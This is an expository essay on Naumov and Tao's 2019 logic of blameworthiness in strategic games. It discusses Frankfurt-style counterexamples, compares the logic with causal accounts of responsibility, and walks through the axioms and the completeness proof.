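# "Blameworthiness in Strategic Games" by Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao (AAAI 2019)

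## The question the paper asks and the principle it starts from

*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2019) is a paper in mathematical logic by Pavel Naumov, then at Claremont McKenna College in California, and Jia Tao of Lafayette College in Pennsylvania. They posted a preprint in September 2018, and the final version appeared in July 2019 in the proceedings of the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), on pages 3011–3018. Under the paper's central definition, a group of agents is blamable for something if it is true and the group had a strategy that would have prevented it.

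Naumov and Tao acknowledge at the start that there are several notions of group responsibility. They choose this one, define it exactly, and ask what general laws it obeys. For example, they ask whether a group with no members can be to blame, and whether a group is to blame whenever a smaller group within it is. Their main result is a short list of axioms, with a proof that the list is sound (the axioms prove only statements that hold in every situation of the kind they study) and complete (the axioms prove all such statements).

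### The shooting and the two charges

Naumov and Tao introduce their definition with a news story, which they use only to distinguish two kinds of accusation. On the morning of 20 July 2018, in the small town of Muscoy in Southern California, a four-year-old boy found a handgun and accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin, who died in hospital about an hour later. The San Bernardino County Sheriff's Department, in *Investigation continues into the accidental shooting of a two year old* (2018), said that the girl's grandfather had left the gun where the children could reach it. Deputies arrested him for child endangerment and possession of a firearm by a felon. Several other adults were in the house at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4-year-old accidentally shoots and kills toddler cousin in San Bernardino County*. All of these details come from police statements on the day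 of the arrest, and an arrest does not establish guilt.

California law forbids anyone with a felony conviction from having a gun. Naumov and Tao assume that the grandfather knew this. If he did, keeping the gun guaranteed that he would break the law, whatever anyone else did that morning.

The endangerment charge is based instead on the fact that he could have prevented the child's death by putting the gun somewhere safe. Naumov and Tao write that he never intended the death and took no action that would force it. The gun might have lain where he left it all day without anyone touching it.

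Logicians call the kind of responsibility in the firearm charge *seeing to it*. An agent sees to it that something is the case when the agent's actual action guarantees it. Naumov and Tao use the word "blameworthiness" for the kind in the endangerment charge, where the result came about and the agent had a way to prevent it. Later papers often call this *counterfactual responsibility*, because it depends on something the agent could have done and did not do. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) uses that name and describes seeing to it as the other form that researchers commonly study.

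### The principle of alternative possibilities

The definition draws on the old idea that "I couldn't help it" is a good excuse if it is true. Naumov and Tao take their statement of this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) stated the principle that a person is "morally responsible for what he has done only if he ...". He named it the principle of alternate possibilities, though most later writers, including Naumov and Tao, say "alternative".

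Frankfurt named the principle of alternate possibilities in order to reject it. He observed that almost nobody denied it, not even philosophers who disagreed about nearly everything else to do with free will. But he argued that circumstances can leave a person no alternative without being the reason he acts. For example, someone may do a thing for his own reasons while another person stands by, ready to force him to do it. If the lack of alternatives doesn't help explain why he acted, Frankfurt argued, it shouldn't help excuse him. He proposed instead the narrower principle that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

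Naumov and Tao do not say that Frankfurt considers the principle false. They write only that it has "many limitations that Frankfurt discusses" and give coercion as their example. This is an odd choice, because coercion seems to fit the principle best. The victim of a serious threat seems to have no choice, and we excuse him. Frankfurt argued that we excuse the victim because the threat moved him to act, not because he lacked a choice. Mohsen and Naumov are more forthcoming in a footnote to *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), where they acknowledge that Frankfurt constructed examples in which the definition fails to capture the intuitive notion of moral responsibility.

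Frankfurt's argument casts doubt on whether "blameworthiness" is the right name for what the paper studies, but it doesn't affect the mathematics. One can study the laws of "it happened, and they could have prevented it" whether or not that phrase captures moral blame.

The definition also differs from the principle in a way unrelated to Frankfurt's objection. The words "only if" make the ability to do otherwise necessary for responsibility, but other conditions may be necessary too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) suggests knowledge as one. A man who takes a colleague's lunch, having reasonably mistaken it for his own, could have left it alone, yet we would hesitate to blame him. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of formal work on causes and responsibility, likewise describes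 the power to prevent an event as a *necessary* condition in the game-based accounts it covers. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, agents are blameworthy for an event if and only if it happened and they had the power to prevent it, regardless of what they knew or wanted.

Naumov and Tao also extend the principle from actions to their results. Frankfurt wrote about what a person has done, while the endangerment charge concerns something the grandfather did not do and what resulted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the principle works differently for omissions and consequences, such as those of a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown. The 2019 definition does not make this distinction. A group can be blamable for any statement about what happened, whether it describes an act, a failure to act or an outcome.

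### Blame and the law of negligence

In moving from the shooting to blame in general, Naumov and Tao appeal to the law at one point. They write that blameworthiness is "tightly connected to the legal liability for negligence" and cite Goudkamp's *The Spurious Relationship Between Moral Blameworthiness and Liability for Negligence* (2004). Goudkamp argues for the opposite conclusion, as the title suggests.

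The article sets out the traditional view and six features of negligence law that support it. One of them comes close to the idea in the 2019 paper, because some legal writers ground blame in the capacity to avoid the harm. They add that nobody has that capacity without being able to foresee the harm, a condition that Naumov and Tao leave out. Goudkamp then gives five respects in which the law and moral blame differ, and two of the cases bear directly on the definition. Courts hold an insane defendant to the standard of a reasonable person even if he was incapable of meeting it, so someone who could not have done otherwise can be liable. An exceptionally talented surgeon who blunders is not liable as long as the work met the standard of a reasonable surgeon, even though this surgeon could have done better and spared the patient.

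Goudkamp was also writing about tort, the law of compensation between private parties, while the grandfather's arrest was a criminal matter. The article is good evidence that many judges and scholars believe blame and negligence are closely linked, but it is not evidence that they are right.

### Games, coalitions and strategies

Naumov and Tao use terms from game theory to define "could have prevented it" mathematically. An *agent* is anyone or anything that makes a choice. In a *strategic game*, all agents choose one action each at the same time, so none of them can wait to see what the others do. A *play* is one way the game could go, made up of an action for every agent and an outcome. Plays with the same actions may have different outcomes, which allows for luck.

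A *coalition* is any set of agents, including a single agent, all agents together and the empty set. Its members need not have agreed on anything or even know of one another. A *strategy* of a coalition is a choice of one action for each member. The strategy *prevents* a statement if the statement is false in every play in which the members follow the strategy, whatever the other agents do.

A gate has two bolts and two guards, Ruth and Sam. Each guard either slides one bolt across or leaves it, and the gate is shut if at least one bolt is across. Both leave their bolts, so the gate stays open. Ruth had a strategy to prevent this, since sliding her bolt would have shut the gate no matter what Sam did. She is therefore blamable for the open gate, and so is Sam, for the same reason. But neither of them saw to it that the gate was open, because the other could still have shut it.

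On another night both slide their bolts, and a colleague spends the night outside. This time Ruth did see to it that the gate was shut. She is still not blamable for it, because Sam could have slid his bolt even if she had left hers alone, so she had no strategy that guaranteed an open gate. The coalition of Ruth and Sam did have one, so it is blamable. Seeing to an outcome is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being blamable for it.

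An open gate was possible on that second night, but it was not within Ruth's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same distinction with a skydiver who has left the plane. It is logically possible for her to float in midair, but she has no ability to do so. A formal language needs *modal operators* to express this distinction. The truth of a statement built with an ordinary connective such as "not" depends only on the facts of the actual play. For example, "the gate is not open" is true exactly when "the gate is open" is false. The truth of a statement built with a modal operator also depends on how things might have gone. The language of the 2019 paper has two basic modal operators. For any statement φ, N φ (necessity) means that φ is true in every play of the game, and B_C φ means that coalition C is blamable for φ, which is the case when φ is true in the actual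 play and C had a strategy to prevent it. N is also used to define N̄ φ (possibility), which means that φ is true in at least one play.

An agent may have a strategy in this sense without being able to recognise it. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2009), in *What groups do, can do, and know they can do*, describe Ann, who is blind and alone in a room with a switch that reverses the state of the light. Either flipping the switch or leaving it alone is certain to result in the light being on, but she cannot tell which, because she cannot tell whether it is on already. If the light is off and she leaves the switch alone, she is blamable for the dark room under Naumov and Tao's definition. Broersen and his colleagues added a knowledge operator to their logic to deal with such cases, but Naumov and Tao's language does not have one.

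### Earlier logics of ability, action and cause

The games come from the logician Marc Pauly. His *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) proposed a logic with an operator for what a coalition can guarantee, and *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) developed it further. The operator describes only ability, so it can be true of a coalition that does nothing, and it doesn't describe how the game actually went. Naumov and Tao add what actually happened. In effect, a coalition is blamable for φ when φ is true and the coalition could have guaranteed that φ was false.

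A separate family of logics, abbreviated STIT, deals with seeing to it that something happens. Ming Xu gave a complete set of axioms for individual agents in 1998, and Broersen and colleagues extended the system to groups in 2009. They also translated Pauly's logic into theirs, so that "a group can bring something about" becomes "it is possible that the group sees to it."

Naumov and Tao set their system apart from both by noting that the definition of responsibility there does not assume the principle of alternative possibilities. This is right in substance, but one version of the definition does require an alternative, though a weaker one than blame requires. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) lay out two versions in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*. In the simpler version, named after Brian Chellas, an agent sees to it that φ if φ holds in every course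 of events compatible with the agent's present choice. By this definition, everyone sees to whatever was inevitable. The "deliberative" version avoids this by also requiring at least one possible course of events in which φ is false. On the night Ruth slid her bolt, the gate could have been open with Sam's help, which meets this added requirement but not the stronger one for blame.

The principle had already entered computer science through the study of causes. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causation as a relation between variables, using a counterfactual test: roughly, the effect would not have occurred had the cause been different. In 2018 Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner used a similar setting to define *degrees* of blameworthiness, whereas Naumov and Tao define only whether someone is blameworthy. Naumov and Tao call their definition "arguably, more succinct" because Pauly's games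 already distinguish agents from outcomes. Their definition also differs from the simplest counterfactual test, which holds other people's choices fixed. If Ruth alone slides her bolt, she passes that test as a cause, since the gate would have been open had she not done so. But she isn't blameworthy under Naumov and Tao's definition, because she had no strategy that would have kept the gate open whatever Sam did.

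Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, had already tied group responsibility to the power to avoid an outcome, but their definitions differ from Naumov and Tao's. They call a coalition *responsible* for an outcome if it can prevent the outcome and is contained in every other coalition that can. A coalition is *weakly responsible* if it can prevent the outcome and no smaller part of it can. In one of their examples, two drivers will crash if both set off, unless a relative of one of them poisons that driver first. Each of the three people can prevent the crash alone, so each is weakly responsible, but no coalition is responsible in the strict sense.

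Neither version requires the crash to happen. Bulling and Dastani describe a standing power and state that it does not imply blameworthiness, which they think also requires free choice and knowledge of the bad consequences. Naumov and Tao require the outcome to have occurred, and they drop the condition that the coalition be as small as possible.

A closer precedent is Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber's work on the logic of counterfactual emotions. Bulling and Dastani describe that logic as concerning a group that could have prevented something that happened. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* lists Lorini and Schwarzentruber's 2011 paper alongside those of Naumov and Tao as earlier studies of counterfactual responsibility in strategic games. The idea of combining an actual result with the power to have prevented it was therefore in print before 2018, and the 2019 paper's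 originality lies mainly in its axioms and the proof that they are complete.

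## The definition of blame, tested on cases

### The game and the truth condition

Naumov and Tao fix a set of agents and define a game as a list (Δ, Ω, P, π). Δ is a non-empty set of actions from which every agent chooses. Ω is a set of outcomes. P is the set of plays, written as pairs (δ, ω), where δ gives every agent's action and ω is the outcome. The *valuation* π assigns to each basic statement the set of plays in which that statement is true.

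P can be any set of such pairs, so a combination of actions may have more than one possible outcome, or none. In Pauly's games, by contrast, the agents' actions together determine the outcome. Naumov and Tao point out that their approach is more general and needs fewer axioms.

The valuation also differs from earlier work, in which basic statements usually describe outcomes. Here they describe whole plays, so they can mention what people did as well as what happened as a result. Naumov and Tao give the example that either the grandfather locked his gun or his granddaughter is dead. If we know only that the girl is alive, we can't tell whether this is true.

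A basic statement is true in a play if π lists that play for it. "Not" and N work as before, and "if φ then ψ" is true in the plays where φ is false or ψ is true. Finally, B_C φ is true in a play (δ, ω) if two conditions hold:

1. φ is true in (δ, ω).
2. Coalition C has a strategy s such that φ is false in every play (δ′, ω′) in P in which each member of C takes the action that s assigns.

Condition 2 doesn't depend on how the game was actually played, including what the other agents did. The strategy must also prevent φ however chance turns out, so a strategy that only makes φ unlikely is not enough.

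### The shooting as a game

Naumov and Tao turn the Muscoy shooting into a game with one agent, the grandfather, who can hide the gun or expose it. The game has three plays: (hide, alive), (expose, alive) and (expose, dead). They list these plays but don't analyze them, so the verdicts that follow are worked out from their definition.

The grandfather is blamable for the death in (expose, dead), because the girl is alive in the only play in which he hides the gun. He is not blamable for a death in (expose, alive), because nobody dies. He does the same thing in both plays, so whether he is blamable for a death depends only on luck. He is blamable in both plays for the gun being exposed.

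In (hide, alive) he is "blamable" for the gun being hidden, because the gun is hidden and he could have left it out. The word carries no disapproval in this logic, because neither condition requires φ to be bad.

Now suppose that the four-year-old is a second agent, who can pick up a gun he finds or leave it alone, and that the girl can die only if the gun is out and he picks it up. In the play where she dies, the grandfather is blamable as before, and so is the boy, because he could have kept her alive by leaving the gun alone, whatever his grandfather did. The definition does not depend on what agents know, so it treats a careless adult and a small child alike. Naumov and Tao later combined blame with knowledge in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018).

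### Two rescuers

A man lies trapped under a beam, and Ann and Bob can free him only if both pull. Ann pulls, Bob doesn't, and the man dies. Naumov and Tao discuss no case of this kind, but under their definition Bob is not blamable for the death, because the game includes a play in which he pulls, Ann doesn't, and the man still dies. Ann is not blamable either, because her pulling doesn't guarantee the man's survival. The coalition of Ann and Bob is blamable, since the man lives if both pull.

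Most people would blame only Bob. Ann pulled, so the man would have lived if Bob had done his part. Under the definition, Bob is excused because Ann might not have pulled, even though she did.

This verdict seems deliberate, because later work on the same notion also requires a guarantee. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a collision between a car and the heavy lorry behind it. On the paper's account, the lorry driver is not counterfactually responsible for the collision, because nothing he could have done would have guaranteed avoiding it.

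Halpern and Pearl's test for causes gives a different answer about Bob. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) describes the test as holding a suitably chosen set of variables at their actual values, changing the candidate cause, and checking whether the effect disappears. If we keep Ann's pull and make Bob pull too, the man lives, so Bob's failure to pull caused the death. If we keep Bob's failure and make Ann stand idle, the man still dies, so Ann's pull was not a cause. The test therefore singles out Bob, in line with common sense.

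The two approaches are closer when each of two people's actions is enough to cause the harm. Beckers borrows a case in which two snipers shoot a victim at the same instant and each bullet is fatal. The victim would still die if only one sniper acted differently, so neither shot alone passes Halpern and Pearl's test, but the two shots together do. Halpern then counts each part of such a joint cause as a cause. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the snipers are blamable as a pair but not individually. Beckers considers each sniper "clearly responsible".

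Statements can describe whole plays, so we can choose a more detailed one, such as "Ann pulled and the man died". Bob is blamable for this statement, but so is Ann. Bob could have prevented it by pulling, because either Ann pulls too and the man lives, or she doesn't and the first half is false. Ann could have prevented it by not pulling, so she is blamable for a statement that includes the man's death even though she did everything right.

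The verdict on Bob also depends on Ann and Bob acting at the same time. If Ann pulls first and Bob then decides, his choice determines whether the man lives. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* makes the general point that the order of decisions matters in ascribing counterfactual responsibility.

### Frankfurt's counterexample

Frankfurt's attack on the principle of alternative possibilities is a harder test, because the definition rests on that principle. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, he discusses threats before giving his main example. Jones has already decided, for his own reasons, to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He does it, but only for his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks the threat does not change Jones's responsibility. But a defender of the principle can answer that Jones was still free to defy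 the threat and accept the penalty.

Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action and watches him as he decides. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make sure that Jones decides to do it and does it. Frankfurt leaves open whether Black would use a threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides on the action unprompted, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise.

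The 1969 article doesn't specify the action. In the version discussed in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'* (Alvarez 2009), Jones shoots Smith. This becomes a game if Jones can either shoot or hold back, Black can either stand ready or stay away, and any shot kills.

| Jones | Black | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| shoots | stands ready | Jones shoots unforced and Smith dies |
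| shoots | stays away | Jones shoots unforced and Smith dies |
| holds back | stands ready | Black forces the shot and Smith dies |
| holds back | stays away | Smith lives |

The top row shows what happened. By the definition, Jones is not blamable for Smith's death, because Smith also dies if Jones does not shoot while Black stands ready. Black is not blamable either, because Jones might shoot without him. Jones and Black together are blamable, although Black took no action.

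Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine, or natural forces with no will, could take Black's place. Black's intervention then becomes part of the rules, leaving only the two rows in which he stands ready. Smith dies in both, so no coalition is blamable for his death. Whether anyone is to blame therefore depends on whether the person who builds the game counts Black as an agent.

In both games Jones is blamable for something else, namely that he shot Smith *unforced*. He could have made that false by holding back, whatever Black did. Defenders of the principle have relied on the same alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits one version of this defense to Naylor, who argued in 1984 that Jones could have avoided doing the act on his own, and that this makes him responsible.

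John Martin Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and considers them too slight to matter. If Jones had not acted on his own, he would have been Black's puppet. It is hard to see how an alternative in which Jones does nothing could explain his responsibility for what he actually did. Some defenders answer that the alternative matters as a sign that nothing determined Jones's choice. Others say it is enough that Jones would have refrained from the particular choice he made.

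Ann's case gives some support to Fischer. She is blamable for "Ann pulled and the man died" only because she could have stood idle, so being blamable for a statement this detailed is weak evidence of responsibility. Giving Jones the action "holds back" also assumes part of what is in dispute. Frankfurt's Black steps in before Jones has decided, so "holds back" can stand for little more than being about to decide against shooting. Without that option, Jones has a single action and is blamable for nothing, because he could not have prevented anything that happened.

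Alvarez defends the principle differently. A counterexample requires an action that Jones is responsible for and could not have avoided, so the forced shot must be Jones's action. But if an earthquake moves Jim's limbs exactly as they move when he dances the samba, Jim has not danced. Likewise, if Black produces events in Jones's brain or movements of his body, Jones has not acted. If the forced shot is Jones's action, then he must have had enough control to hold back, so he could have avoided it.

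In the game, this becomes a disagreement about whether the valuation should make "Jones shot Smith" true in the row where Black forces the shot. Frankfurt holds that Jones "performs the same action" with or without the intervention, so the statement is true in that row and Jones is not blamable for it. On Alvarez's view, the statement is false in that row and Jones is blamable. The logic works with either valuation and provides no basis for choosing between them.

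Other defenders pose a dilemma about how Black knows when to step in, since he must rely on some earlier sign of what Jones will choose. If the sign determines the choice, many defenders will deny that Jones is responsible, and if it doesn't, Jones could still have chosen otherwise. Derk Pereboom replied with the case of a tax evader who could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. A device would intervene if such a reason occurred to him, but none does. Pereboom argues that the evader could not have chosen otherwise, even though his choice was not determined in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, little consensus has emerged from this literature.

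Even if the defenders are right, that would not justify the verdict that Jones is not blamable for Smith's *death*. As Alvarez reads the principle, a person is responsible for an action and its result only if he could have refrained from the action. He needn't have been able to prevent the result. Naumov and Tao do require that, so they need the stronger principle that a person is responsible for a consequence only if he could have prevented it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts this principle from Peter van Inwagen.

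This stronger principle also has counterexamples. It has some appeal, because if Smith would have died whatever Jones decided, his death doesn't seem to depend on Jones's decision. But William Rowe imagines that you throw a switch and send a train down a track where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, someone else was ready to throw the switch if you didn't. Rowe holds you responsible for the dog's death, although you could not have prevented it.

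Beckers reaches the same kind of verdict about a Frankfurt case in which Jones poisons Smith. If Jones had not done so, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Halpern and Pearl's test lets us hold fixed that Jones fired no gun. Smith then lives if Jones doesn't poison him, so the poisoning caused the death. Jones also believed that the death depended on the poison, which meets Beckers's separate belief condition, so he is responsible.

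The causal test here holds fixed the fact that Jones did not fire, even though he would have fired if he had not used poison. This makes it possible to identify what actually killed Smith. Blame under Naumov and Tao's definition depends only on what Jones could have guaranteed, and Black's readiness affects that as much as anything Black does. The causal test seems better for assigning blame to Jones.

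### Games that end without an outcome

A different kind of oddity arises because a game can have any set of plays. Naumov and Tao allow a combination of actions to end the game without an outcome, so no play contains that combination. Suppose the grandfather has a third action, "abort", that occurs in no play. Condition 2 requires φ to be false in every play in which he aborts. There are no such plays, so the condition holds for every φ.

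He is then blamable for everything that is true. In (hide, alive) he is blamable for his granddaughter being alive, and even for the tautology that she is either alive or not alive. The same is true of any coalition that can end the game in this way. Naumov and Tao mention that if every combination of actions had to have an outcome, they would need to add the axiom that no coalition is blamable for a tautology.

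The result makes sense if "prevent φ" means "make sure that the game never reaches a play in which φ is true", because stopping the game does that. But this is a poor account of blame, and a modeller can accidentally let agents stop the game. All agents share one set of actions, so in the game with the boy, "hide" is formally available to him and "pick up" to his grandfather. If the modeller leaves out the plays in which either takes an action meant for the other, each can end the game and is blamable for every true statement. The modeller can fix this by giving those actions outcomes, for example by treating the grandfather's "pick up" as another way of exposing the gun.

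### The cost of prevention

The definition also takes no account of how much an agent would have suffered by preventing the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Keyne, who hands his wallet to a mugger who threatens to kill him. Philosophers disagree about whether he could have refused. Alvarez argues that threats never remove an option and only make it very unpleasant. If we model refusing as one of Keyne's actions, he is blamable for handing over his wallet, just as if he had given it away on a whim.

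In *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, Cao and Naumov (2019) responded to this problem by giving every action a cost. Their motivating case is that of Little Yueyue, a two-year-old whom a van ran over in Foshan, China, in October 2011. Eighteen people passed her before a stranger moved her to the side of the road, and she later died in hospital. Some people declined to blame the passers-by because helping had become risky. In an earlier case in Nanjing, a court had ordered a man who took a fallen woman to hospital to pay 40 per cent of her medical costs.

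Cao and Naumov take from the philosopher Shelly Kagan the idea that the more someone would have had to sacrifice to prevent a harm, the less we should blame them. They write B_C^s φ for "φ is true and C had a strategy to prevent it with a total sacrifice of at most s". They call s the degree of blame, but a higher s means a weaker accusation, because preventing φ may have required a larger sacrifice.

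Naumov and Tao's simplified game has three passers-by, each of whom can help at a cost of 1,000 yuan or ignore the girl at no cost. Either of the first two can save her, while the third arrives too late. Under the paper's definition, if all three ignore her, each of the first two is blamable at a limit of 1,000 yuan but not at 999. The third is not blamable alone at any limit.

The cost here is the full cost of the preventive action, which Cao and Naumov call the *absolute* sacrifice. The *relative* sacrifice is how much more that action would have cost than what the person actually did. To defend using absolute sacrifice, they imagine that the first passer-by was on his way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his ill child. If he had bought it, helping the girl instead would have cost him no more than the wheelchair, but he would have given up something important. They concede that relative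 sacrifice suits other cases better, such as a firm that skimps on safety when spending a little more could have prevented an accident.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use relative cost in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Their degree of blame depends on how much less likely another action would have made the outcome, and it is lower if that action would have cost more. An adjustable number sets how much cost counts. Because their measure uses likelihoods and doesn't require that the other action would have guaranteed a different outcome, Bob also bears some blame for the trapped man's death, as long as there was some chance that Ann would pull and pulling would have cost him little.

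## The axioms and the proof that they are complete

The verdicts on Jones and on the two rescuers depended on how the modeller set up the game. Other statements about blame are true in every play of every game, and Naumov and Tao aim to derive all of them from eight axioms and two rules.

In the formulas below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". The letters φ, ψ and χ stand for any statements, and C and D for any coalitions. ⊤ is a tautology, such as "the gate is open or it is not", and ⊥ is a contradiction.

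### The eight axioms and two rules

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | N φ → φ and B_C φ → φ | What is true in every play is true in this one. A coalition is blamable only for what is true. |
| Distributivity | N(φ → ψ) → (N φ → N ψ) | If φ implies ψ in every play, and φ is true in every play, then so is ψ. |
| Negative Introspection | ¬N φ → N ¬N φ | If φ is not true in every play, then "φ is not true in every play" is itself true in every play. |
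| None to Blame | ¬B_∅ φ | The coalition with no members is blamable for nothing. |
| Joint Responsibility | N̄ B_C φ ∧ N̄ B_D ψ → (φ ∨ ψ → B_{C∪D}(φ ∨ ψ)), if C and D have no common member | If C is blamable for φ in some play and D is blamable for ψ in some play, then C and D together are blamable for "φ or ψ" whenever it is true. |
| Blame for Cause | N(φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ)) | If φ implies ψ in every play, then a coalition blamable for ψ is also blamable for φ, provided φ is true. |
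| Monotonicity | B_C φ → B_D φ, if D includes all of C | If part of a coalition is blamable for something, so is the whole coalition. |
| Fairness | B_C φ → N(φ → B_C φ) | If C is blamable for φ in one play, it is blamable for φ in every play in which φ is true. |

The system also takes every tautology of propositional logic as an axiom. Its two rules are Modus Ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) and Necessitation (from φ, infer N φ). Necessitation applies only to statements provable from the axioms, so we cannot assume that the gate is open tonight and infer that it is open in every play.

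Distributivity, Negative Introspection, the first half of Truth, and Necessitation make N a necessity operator that obeys the standard system S5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) calls an operator that covers every state of a model the universal modality. N is such an operator, with plays as the states.

The remaining axioms concern blame. None to Blame holds because the empty coalition has only one strategy, which is compatible with every play. That strategy prevents φ only if φ is false in every play, in which case there is nothing to blame the coalition for. Monotonicity holds because a strategy that prevents φ whatever the other agents do still prevents it when some of them join the coalition. Whether it is reasonable to blame the larger group is a separate question. Fairness holds because whether a coalition has a strategy to prevent φ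 does not depend on how the game was actually played.

### Two guards and two doors

Joint Responsibility is the least obvious of the axioms. Suppose a storeroom has an east door, which only Ruth can lock, and a west door, which only Sam can lock. A thief may try one of the doors. Ruth can prevent a theft through the east door, and Sam can prevent a theft through the west door. Neither can prevent all theft alone, because the other might leave their door unlocked, but together they can by locking both doors. If a theft occurs, they are therefore blamable for it as a coalition.

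The thief uses only one door, so there is no play in which Ruth is blamable for a theft through the east door and Sam for a theft through the west door. This is why the axiom requires only that each of them be blamable in *some* play. The coalitions must also have no common member. If Ruth guards the storeroom alone and has time to lock only one door, she can prevent a theft through either door, but she cannot guarantee that there will be no theft.

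Pauly's logic of ability has a similar axiom, Cooperation. If S_C φ means that coalition C has a strategy to ensure φ, the axiom is S_C φ ∧ S_D ψ → S_{C∪D}(φ ∧ ψ), again for coalitions with no common member. Ruth can ensure that nobody steals through the east door and Sam can ensure the same for the west door, so together they can ensure both. Joint Responsibility has "or" where Cooperation has "and", because preventing "φ or ψ" means making both φ and ψ false.

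Naumov and Tao also note a remote resemblance to Xu's axiom for seeing to it. By that axiom, if each of several agents sees to something in some play, then they all do so at once in some play. The case of the single thief shows that the corresponding claim about blame is false.

### What counts as a cause

The name "Blame for Cause" is misleading. Naumov and Tao call φ a "cause" of ψ, in quotation marks, if φ implies ψ in every play. For example, "the girl died and it was Friday" implies "the girl died". The shooting took place on a Friday, so if the grandfather is blamable for the death, he is also blamable for "the girl died and it was Friday". Nobody would say the longer statement describes a cause of the death. The axiom holds because a strategy that prevents ψ also prevents any φ that implies ψ.

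A coalition blamable for a statement is not always blamable for what that statement implies. Ann was blamable for "Ann pulled and the man died" but not for the man's death. Adding true details to a statement can make more coalitions blamable for it, but never fewer.

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao reverse the implication when they informally explain a similar axiom. They write that a coalition with a strategy to prevent a known cause can also prevent what the cause implies. But a theft through the east door implies a theft, and Ruth can prevent a theft through that door without being able to prevent every theft. The mistake does not affect their formal axiom or its proof.

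### A sample derivation

Naumov and Tao's first example of a formal proof is that a coalition blamable for φ is also blamable for *being blamable* for φ:

1. B_C φ → φ is an instance of Truth.
2. N(B_C φ → φ) follows from step 1 by Necessitation.
3. N(B_C φ → φ) → (B_C φ → (B_C φ → B_C B_C φ)) is an instance of Blame for Cause, with B_C φ in place of φ and φ in place of ψ.
4. B_C φ → (B_C φ → B_C B_C φ) follows from steps 2 and 3 by Modus Ponens.
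5. B_C φ → B_C B_C φ follows from step 4 by propositional logic, since step 4 only repeats the same condition.

The Truth axiom gives the converse, so B_C B_C φ and B_C φ are equivalent. This fits the definition, because if the grandfather had prevented the death, he would also have prevented himself from being blamable for it.

Naumov and Tao also derive N̄ B_C φ → (φ → B_C φ) from Fairness and the axioms for N, and the completeness proof relies on it. It means that if C is blamable for φ in some play, then C is blamable for φ in every play where φ is true.

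### Soundness

Naumov and Tao prove that the system is sound by checking that each axiom is true in every play of every game and that the rules preserve this property. The proof for Joint Responsibility combines two strategies. If C is blamable for φ in some play, C has a strategy that prevents φ. Likewise, if D is blamable for ψ in some play, D has a strategy that prevents ψ. The coalitions have no members in common, so C and D can follow their strategies at the same time. Whenever they do, φ and ψ are both false, and so is "φ or ψ". C and D together are therefore blamable for "φ or ψ" in any play where it is true.

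This argument relies on counting a strategy as preventing φ even when the strategy has no outcome. Suppose that the guards share a single key, so they cannot both lock their doors, and the modeller leaves out all the plays in which both do. The strategy "both lock" then prevents a theft only because no play contains it. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, count a joint action as available only if it has an outcome. By that standard, the guards cannot rule out a theft. Li and Ju argue that coalition logics should not assume that separate coalitions can always combine their available actions.

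### How the completeness proof works

Completeness means that the axioms prove every statement that is true in every play of every game. Naumov and Tao prove the equivalent claim that any statement the axioms do not prove is false in some play of some game. They construct this game from the statements of the language.

A set of statements is *consistent* if one cannot derive a contradiction from it using the axioms. A consistent set is *maximal* if adding any other statement would make it inconsistent. For every statement φ, a maximal consistent set contains either φ or ¬φ, so it is like a complete description of one way the game might go. Every consistent set is part of a maximal one, by a standard result called Lindenbaum's lemma.

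Naumov and Tao start with one maximal consistent set, ω₀, and define a *canonical game*:

- The outcomes are all the maximal consistent sets that contain every φ for which N φ is in ω₀.
- The actions are the statements of the language. An agent who chooses ψ *vetoes* ψ.
- A veto of ψ succeeds if every member of some coalition C casts it and N̄ B_C ψ is in ω₀, which means that C could be blamable for ψ. A combination of actions can lead to any outcome that contains the negation of every successfully vetoed statement.
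- A basic statement is true in a play if the outcome of the play contains it.

If ω₀ describes the storeroom, Ruth can successfully veto "there is a theft through the east door" by herself. Her veto of "there is a theft" succeeds only if Sam casts the same veto.

The central claim, the *truth lemma*, is that a statement is true in a play of the canonical game exactly when the outcome contains it. Naumov and Tao start with basic statements, for which this is true by definition, and then prove it for longer ones. The cases of "not" and "if … then" follow because the outcomes are maximal and consistent, and the case of N follows from the S5 axioms, but the case of blame is harder to prove.

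Suppose that an outcome ω contains B_C φ. Then ω also contains φ, by Truth, and ω₀ contains N̄ B_C φ. The members of C can therefore successfully veto φ by all choosing φ. This gives them a strategy to prevent φ, so C is blamable for φ under the definition.

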